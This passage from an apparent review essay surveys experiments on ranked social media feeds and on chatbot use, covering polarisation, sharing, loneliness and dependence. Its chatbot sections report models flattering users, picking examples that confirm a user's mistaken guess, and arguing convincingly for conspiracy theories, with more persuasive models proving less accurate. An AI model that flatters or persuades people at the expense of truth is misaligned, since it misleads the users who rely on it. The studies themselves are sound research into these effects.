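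Ebster and colleagues suggest treating personalised selection, infinite scroll and speed as separate features of short-video apps. Some researchers have begun to test such features separately. Meinhardt and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people reported 21% less distraction after the researchers switched off features such as infinite scroll. The experiment tested the design of the page, which a company could change without changing its ranking formula.

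Experiments that switched people from ranked to chronological feeds have found that they spend less time on the app, but the experiments were mainly about politics. A direct test of attention would give two groups the same app and pool of videos, rank one group's feed for watch time and the other's for something else, and then measure everyone's focus a few weeks later.

The effect of ranking would probably be small. If ranking accounted for a quarter of the improvement that Castelo and colleagues found, its effect would be about 0.06 standard deviations, and the trial would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to detect it reliably. Paying all 8,800 participants the $80 that each American received for completing the Castelo study would take about $700,000, before any other costs. An outside laboratory would also need the platform's permission to change the ranking. A large platform could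 find 8,800 users in minutes, but it would have to ask them to take a five-minute attention test.

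## What feed experiments show about political judgement, 2020 to 2026

A voter who concentrates well can still judge a policy badly because she has heard only one side or believes something false. Suppose her city is about to vote on charging drivers to enter the centre. To deliberate, which means weighing reasons and opposing views before deciding, she needs accurate facts and the best arguments on each side. She also has to be willing to hear out people she disagrees with, and to ask whether a striking claim is true before she passes it on. If she deliberates with other people, they have to respond to what she actually said.

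A feed could help or hinder her at each of these steps. Researchers have measured some of them in experiments: how many hostile or unreliable posts people see, what they know, what they think about policies, how they feel about the other party, and how well they tell true claims from false ones. Nearly all of these experiments studied Americans, and many compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first.

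### Facebook and Instagram without ranking

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of academics change what consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and couldn't censor the findings, according to the team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* reports that nearly 200,000 people volunteered across the whole project.

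In the trial led by Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan, some volunteers had a chronological feed for three months while others kept the ranked one. Those with ranked feeds spent 73% more time a day on the platform than the average US user, and those with chronological feeds spent 37% more, so switching off the ranking cut use by about a fifth.

It also changed what people saw. Applying the reported percentage changes to the average Facebook feed gives these shares:

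| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 13.5% | 15.6% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The chronological feed had mixed results for someone who wants to deliberate. It was more civil and had more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, but it was less reliable. On Instagram the changes were smaller, and uncivil posts didn't decrease.

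The trial found no significant change in people's views on issues, their political knowledge or their affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party). It was large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or a little under 0.03 a year. So three months without ranking didn't undo much more than a year of that growth, if it undid any.

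Two related trials on Facebook also found no significant effect on polarisation. One reduced posts from politically like-minded sources, which made up 50.4% of what the median user saw, compared with 14.7% from sources on the other side. The other removed reshared posts, which cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% but left people knowing less about the news. Guess explained that reshares carry more material from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so removing them reduced both.

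### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook had temporarily changed its usual ranked feed during these trials. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, which Guess and his co-authors hadn't reported. Many details are still secret. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, describes 12 of the changes from a leaked congressional memo that he helped to write. For some posts, Facebook reduced distribution in proportion to the probability, as estimated by its software, that the post was hateful or incited violence, so a post rated at 60% lost 60% of its reach. Facebook dropped several of the measures around the start of December and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January.

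In a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of news views after the election. If the emergency measures caused all of that fall, applied throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, Facebook's normal ranking would have shown about 3.4% untrustworthy content without them, instead of 2.6%. The chronological feed would then have shown 28% more untrustworthy content than the normal ranking, instead of 69% more.

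On these assumptions, the chronological feed would still have been less reliable, but by a much smaller margin. The correction is probably too large, because the first 40 of the trial's 90 days came before the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured. Bagchi and colleagues also define untrustworthy sources differently from the original trial.

The measures bear less directly on the results on attitudes. If they made the ranked feed less harmful than usual, the two groups' feeds differed less than they would have in a normal year, and the trial was more likely to miss an effect. The original researchers stand by their results, and had already written that a different ranking system might have produced different ones.

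The dispute has since widened to include whether academics should work with platforms on such terms. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that relying on a company's classifiers and categories makes findings hard to replicate. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, agree that corporations have too much power over data, but reject the claim that the project gave Meta control over how researchers coded their variables. The later experiments avoid the problem because researchers ran them without the platform's help.

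### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

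The ranked tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the largest difference was in anger, which was 0.75 standard deviations higher. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

Readers of the ranked feed felt happier by 0.12 standard deviations, but their anger also rose, by 0.27 standard deviations. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, because they thought a platform that tests for retention would favour pleasant content.

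Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time with the ranked feed, so the gap between what people spend time on and what they say they want seems to be widest in politics.

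The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. It scored roughly 20 tweets per user, giving each 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and showed the ten highest, breaking ties at random. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. But almost all of the reduction came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Users would have a calmer feed but hear less from people who disagree with them, which is a net loss for deliberation.

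A small change seems to avoid this. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible scores, so the researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. Suppose a reader says yes to 14 tweets, four of which attack the other party, and her feed shows ten. Breaking ties at random would include about three of the attacks, while the new rule would include none and still show her only tweets she had said yes to. In the simulation, the rule greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

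The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones by the other side. Participants also reported their feelings about single tweets on the spot, and those feelings may have faded within hours.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to test the effects of hostile posts more directly. When a participant opened X, the extension sent the feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of the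 average participant's feed.

The researchers ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed them. After three days with a normal feed, one treatment group had hostile posts moved far down the feed for a week, and the other had extra hostile posts added. Each treatment group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
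|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party the next day (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |

The effects on warmth are only narrowly statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The emotional effects had faded by the final survey. In total, 74.2% of participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

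A 91% cut and a 23% rise had effects of about the same size, which is odd but may be chance, given how wide the intervals are. The two treatments also changed different kinds of posts. The added posts all agreed with the participant's politics, while the researchers moved down hostile posts from both sides. Posts that attack the other party may cool people's feelings towards it more than posts in which the other party attacks them.

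In Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power*, Chenyan Jia, one of the study's leaders, compares the two-point shift to three years of change in the United States. The comparison helps convey the size of the shift, but people reported it the day after a week's treatment, and it may not last the way the national change clearly has.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* appeared in Science in November 2025. Its results on feelings were almost the same as in the 2024 version, but its results on engagement differed. The 2024 version found no significant difference in time spent or in rates of liking and reposting. The Decoder reports that in the published version, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. A platform that measured total time would count this as a small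 loss, although ScienceBlog reports that these people reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they did see.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports a larger test, in which participants installed an extension that reordered or replaced posts on Facebook, X and Reddit using one of five ranking systems. Four aimed to reduce polarisation, and the fifth added news to improve people's knowledge. The paper's subtitle describes the outcome as "Reducing Polarization on Social Media without Sacrificing Engagement". The analysis excludes anyone who removed the extension within a week or answered no surveys, leaving 9,386 of the 17,095 people who installed it. If one of the ranking systems annoyed people into leaving, excluding them would make that system look better than it was.

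### Turning ranking on and turning it off

Until 2026, research on ranked feeds as companies run them had found no political effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found such effects by testing both turning the feed algorithm on and turning it off.

In 2023 X users could choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked feed. The experiment measured the effect of turning ranking on in the first group and of turning it off in the second.

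| Effect in standard deviations | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

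Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25.2% called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Similarly, 40.9% of those who switched had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed. Democrats' views barely changed, and the shifts seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

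Some participants ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one, 27% more from political activists, 20% more conservative posts and only 3% more liberal posts.

Turning ranking off had no effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this, since that comparison had three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues attribute it to the accounts people follow. For example, a man who has always used the chronological feed might follow two newspapers and a football club. In July he switches to For You, which shows him posts by a conservative activist, and he likes them and follows the activist. If he switches back in September, the system's suggestions will stop, but he will still see everything the activist posts because the chronological feed shows all posts from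 the accounts he follows.

The data fit this explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, and no more likely to follow liberal ones. People who switched it off didn't change the types of account they followed. The researchers also looked at what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. Among people who had spent seven weeks with ranking on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, a rise of 60%, which implies an increase from roughly 15% to 24%.

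Nobody in the trial made both switches, so the full sequence is an inference from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that something they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it. Following conservative accounts also probably explains only part of the effect on opinions. The gap in views of Zelensky was 7.4 percentage points, while the gap in following any conservative account was 3.7, so some people were presumably persuaded just by seeing posts.

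### What this means for the earlier null results

The 2020 trial of chronological feeds tested only the effect of switching ranking off for people who already had ranked feeds. When Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they also found no effect on political attitudes. The null result from Facebook therefore doesn't rule out that ranking had changed people's views years earlier. In 2023, the leaders of the Meta project suggested that the platforms might have been around too long for a three-month change to matter.

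That the two results are compatible is only weak evidence, because Facebook in 2020 and X in 2023 had different users and promoted different things. A feed that promotes activists from both sides equally might produce no overall shift to the left or right. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarisation, the outcome that has drawn most attention in the debate about Facebook, even when they turned ranking on. Their study gives good reason to doubt that Facebook's ranking had no effect on opinions, but it adds no evidence that the ranking made people more hostile to the other side.

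Piccardi and colleagues did change people's feelings, perhaps because their treatment was larger. Their extension cut hostile posts from about 10.6% of the feed to about 1%. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil posts from 3.2% to 1.8% but also added political and untrustworthy ones, so it is an imprecise test of whether hostile posts do harm. The two studies define hostility differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

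The follow mechanism also means that the Twitter audit may understate how much ranking changes what people see. Milli and colleagues used the accounts people followed as a measure of their deliberate choices, but they acknowledge that ranking may have suggested some of those accounts. If it did, the chronological tweets already reflected ranking's influence.

### Deciding what to share

Feeds also prompt readers to react to what they see. *The social media context interferes with truth discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this affects judgement in an online experiment with 3,157 Americans, who saw true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19. People who were also asked whether they would share the headlines were worse at telling which ones were true.

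Epstein suggests in Husain's *On Social Media, Sharing Mindset Makes People Worse at Judging Accuracy* that the mixture of material in a feed adds to the problem, because it is hard to think carefully about serious news when it appears among cat memes and a cousin's baby photos. That is plausible, but the experiment tested the sharing question, not the mixture.

People who can recognise false news may still be willing to share it. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that whether a headline is true has very little influence on whether people say they would share it, while whether it suits their party has much more. When people are asked instead whether the headline is accurate, its truth influences their answers more than whether it suits their party.

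Part of this gap comes from how researchers word their questions. In earlier studies, the accuracy question began "To the best of your knowledge", while the sharing question began "Would you consider". *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (Bell and Buchner, 2024) tested both wordings with both questions on 451 people, mostly German students. The "To the best of your knowledge" wording made people more selective about what they would share but made no difference to their accuracy judgements. The type of question still mattered more than the wording, explaining 27% of the variance not explained by the other factors, compared with 7% for the wording.

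If people share false claims because they aren't thinking about truth, a reminder to consider accuracy should help. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* combines experiments in which some people got such a reminder before saying what they would share. On a scale from 0 to 1, people without a reminder were 0.053 more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The reminder widened this gap by 0.038, or 72%, a large percentage mainly because the initial gap was so small. Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10%.

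None of these experiments involved a ranked feed, and people's sharing doesn't always match what they say they would share. The experiments are relevant to engagement optimisation because a formula that rewards predicted shares gives a company reason to keep the share button visible and to favour posts that people want to pass on. If party loyalty drives sharing more than truth does, the formula will tend to favour posts in other people's feeds on the same basis.

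### Reasoning, discussion and what people post

Most of these trials measure what people think but not how they came to think it. Gauthier and colleagues found that people on the ranked feed became more critical of the Trump investigations, but they can't show whether someone changed his mind because he read a good legal argument or because he saw the same slogan 40 times. Being persuaded by the legal argument would be deliberation, even if the feed had chosen it. The drop in posts from news organisations is a reason for concern, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people saw worse arguments, since the quality of argument varies among both newspapers and activists.

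Feelings towards opponents are an imperfect measure of political judgement too. A voter who is two degrees warmer towards the other party may be more willing to listen to it, or may only have gone a week without seeing its worst supporters. To find out, researchers could ask people to state the best case for a policy they oppose and have others grade the answers without knowing which feed each person had.

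Researchers have studied discussion even less. Piccardi and colleagues counted the replies people wrote and found no significant change, but a count doesn't distinguish a patient correction from an insult. These trials also usually change the feed of only one person in a conversation.

Trials on individual users also don't measure how ranking changes what other people post. Suppose 5% of posts on a platform would be hostile if it had never ranked by engagement. After years of ranking, publishers and politicians have learned that hostility gets attention, as European parties told Facebook's researchers, and the share has risen to 10%. Ranking then raises the share in each feed to 15%. A trial that gives some users a chronological feed will find a difference of 5 percentage points, although the full effect is 10, because those users still see posts that people wrote for the ranked feed.

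Laboratory studies can capture some of this by letting a ranking respond to its audience over time. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rewarding engagement and personalising the ranking together made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more extreme material. To measure the effect on real publishers, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including the people who post. That would shrink the sample, since a trial with 5,000 users in ten cities has only ten independent cases to compare.

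## What studies of chatbot users show about reflection and dependence

A woman who has fallen out with her sister might ask a friend which of them was wrong, and the friend might agree with the sister. A chatbot that has learned to please its users is less likely to do that. If she gets into the habit of asking the chatbot first, she may hear her sister's side less often.

To test whether engagement optimisation has this effect, researchers would need to compare two versions of one chatbot, only one of them trained to bring users back, and measure how people think after using each. Chai compared such versions, with and without a reward model, but measured only conversation length and retention. Most academic researchers have compared agreeable replies with critical ones, or people who use a chatbot with people who don't. Their results apply to engagement optimisation only to the extent that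 it makes chatbots more agreeable or makes people use them more.

### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or condemned what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with an agreeable or critical chatbot for eight turns. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

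| Effect of agreeable replies, compared with critical ones | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, 804 people | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, 801 people | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own dispute in a live chat, 800 people | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received critical replies from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. The agreeable replies mentioned the other person less often, which may be part of the reason. People nevertheless trusted the agreeable chatbot 6 to 9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

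Cheng and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore mean that the agreeable chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one made them less sure, or both. They acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some probably had nothing to apologise for.

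The agreeable chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. When the researchers gave 11 such models Reddit disputes in which the forum's users had sided against the poster, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up study of 1,099 people that compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one. One conversation with the agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so their earlier result may still hold, but the new result is a reason to suspect that the critical chatbot produced part of the gap they found.

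Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many about doubtful decisions such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. At the end, users of the agreeable version showed as much intellectual humility as users of the neutral one. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the agreeable chatbot making people feel nearly as well understood as their friends and family did, so that human company compared less favourably.

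### Is an agreeable adviser worse than none?

Asking an agreeable chatbot could be better than asking nobody, even if it is worse than asking a candid one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared asking a chatbot with asking nobody across 30 kinds of decision, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with someone else. The 1,500 participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot before deciding or decided alone.

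The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% of them had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

A biased adviser can still be informative. If someone wants to put all her savings into shares and a chatbot gives her five reasons to do so and three not to, she still hears the three objections, and she can discount some of the five if she knows that chatbots flatter people. In the study, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

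These results cover a much wider range of decisions than the studies of quarrels. But few people's self-respect depends on a stock forecast, and it may be easier to consider opposing arguments when they don't come from a family member.

### Evidence chosen to fit the user's theory

A chatbot can also mislead people without praising them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, beginning with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Participants guessed the rule over three rounds, and the chatbot supplied a new set after each of the first two guesses.

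Suppose a player thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two". Say 100 possible sets fit the first rule and 10 fit the second. She then sees 8-10-12. If she assumes the chatbot picked at random from the sets that fit the true rule, the chance of seeing that set is 1 in 100 under the first rule and 1 in 10 under the second. The odds are now 10 to 1 in favour of the second rule, which is wrong, and another set that fits both rules raises them to 100 to 1.

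Her reasoning is correct but rests on a false assumption. If the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because she had guessed "going up by two", the example is no evidence for that guess. A random set of even numbers, such as 14-2-8, would have ruled it out immediately.

| How the chatbot chose or presented its examples | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sets that contradicted the player's guess | 14.1% |
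| Instructions to praise the player, but none about examples | 11.8% |
| Sets that fitted the player's guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% |

The version that praised players did no worse than ordinary GPT-5.1, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than the tone. No group played without a chatbot. The group given random examples had the most dropouts, which may have raised its score if confused players left. Training on users' reactions can make models sycophantic, but the experiment can't show whether such training taught GPT-5.1 to choose such unhelpful examples.

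### Noticing flattery and wanting it

Users often notice that a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions of ChatGPT and found people testing it with business ideas they knew were bad. Other users, often dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation and said it helped them. A chatbot that challenged everyone might be worse for some people.

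Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them may not be enough to help them resist its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning reduced their trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations and their wish to return to it by 0.15. It had no reliable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit, since the confidence interval for feeling right runs from a fall of 0.19 standard deviations to a rise of 0.03.

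In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. But in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users seem to like some agreement, but not an unlimited amount. If so, a company's A/B test on return visits would favour a moderately agreeable chatbot over the most sycophantic one.

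### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial of dependence, researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

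People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the trial lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk. A woman whose best friend moved away in the second week, for example, might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but every participant used a chatbot, so the fall could have had another cause, such as the season.

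Participants were randomly assigned a voice. Those given the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than those using text.

Comparing only people who talked for equally long would hide any harm an engaging voice does by keeping people talking for longer, which is the harm that critics of engagement worry about. The voice's advantages also faded among heavier users. The researchers made the voice engaging through written instructions, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a voice to keep people talking.

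### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, about 54% of the 14-day group would be less lonely than the average person in the one-day group. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered the follow-up survey.

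The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person. Their time spent socialising rose by 0.13 standard deviations more than the other group's, but this average difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.077). The gap grew significantly over time. The paper's abstract says deactivation significantly increased time spent socialising, which fits the growing gap better than the average difference.

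About 26% of the one-day group didn't finish, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, who could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI. An effect of 0.10 is small enough that this difference in dropout could matter, although the result was similar when the researchers adjusted for it. Participants also rated their own loneliness and knew which group they were in, which could have affected their ratings. For example, someone who has given up ChatGPT for two weeks may pay more attention to lunches with colleagues.

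Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84.4% of participants, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. While ChatGPT was blocked, some participants asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. A chatbot could have displaced those conversations by being useful, even if nobody had optimised it for engagement.

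Zhao and colleagues also found no difference between heavy and light users in how much they gained from stopping. If time spent using a chatbot caused the loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavy users should have gained most, so this result is a reason not to assume that it did. People who had held an account for longer did gain more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking anyone else.

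### Warm and cold versions of one model

The nearest test of a more engaging chatbot against a less engaging one is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They used a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal calculations towards a particular trait:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state as it writes, v is the direction that makes it seek a relationship with the user, and λ is the strength of the change. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, described feelings and expressed interest in the user, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

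On a 100-point scale, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, but only four points more after the twentieth. They didn't find the warm versions more helpful. They felt about six points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this gap widened over the month. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", because people became more attached to something they enjoyed less.

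A company that tested only first conversations would have overestimated the warm versions' lasting appeal almost threefold. Enjoyment and attachment were highest at moderate warmth, which fits the finding that people like some agreement but not more and more of it.

The trial mainly compared warm versions with cold ones, so like the experiments on quarrels, it exaggerates the difference between the options companies face. Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at λ = 0.28, which is already mildly warm. They also set the warmth themselves, so their trial shows what could happen if engagement training made a chatbot warmer, but not whether such training does.

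### Disclosure, attachment and grief

Warmth raised people's ratings of how comfortable they felt sharing personal information by only 2.5 points out of 100, whereas assigning them to emotional topics instead of political ones raised the ratings by 6.7. The average rating was high in every group, at 68.

In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), Yutong Zhang and colleagues studied people who already used companion chatbots. Using Character.ai for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who disclosed more about themselves. But the study was observational, and lonely people may confide more in a chatbot because they have more to talk about and fewer people to talk to.

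It is also unclear whether strong feelings about a chatbot are attachment in the psychological sense or addiction. A 2026 review in Addictive Behaviors Reports found no proof of either in 12 studies, though this doesn't rule out that some users are addicted. The argument over the word "addiction" resembles the one about social media.

Some users grieve when a chatbot changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts. After Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, the share of negative posts on its forum rose from 13% to 38%. After OpenAI introduced the less flattering GPT-5 in 2025, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone". People who post on these forums are probably more attached than most, and some complaints may have been about the product working less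 well.

Most chats are private, so researchers have few good records of them. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is therefore studying court documents and simulated conversations to learn how unhealthy relationships with chatbots develop, according to *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026).

### Chatbots that argue back

A chatbot can also help people reconsider their beliefs if its makers want it to. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They had GPT-4 Turbo argue against the theory for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

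The chatbot could respond to the specific evidence each person gave. Someone who doubts the moon landings because of a flag in a photograph wants an explanation of the flag, which a general leaflet might not include. Like interaction optimisation, the method depends on tailoring responses to each person, but the researchers used it to challenge people rather than to keep them talking.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. People also rated the chatbot more favourably when it promoted the theory, so a company choosing between the two versions by user ratings would have chosen the one that spread conspiracy theories. Telling the chatbot to use only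 accurate information greatly reduced its ability to spread them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examined what makes political chatbots persuasive by testing 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. Training models specifically to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual shifted opinions by less than one additional percentage point.

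Filling the conversation with factual claims was the most effective approach, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Another paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

The small gain from personalisation is evidence against the common fear that chatbots will sway voters mainly by using personal information about them. It is weaker evidence about the few people who are easiest to influence, because they barely affect the average. The training results are more relevant to engagement. One training method chose among draft replies much as Chai did, but picked the one most likely to change the user's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues' results show that optimising replies for a target other than accuracy can make them less accurate, though their target was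 persuasion rather than engagement.

### Helping groups to discuss

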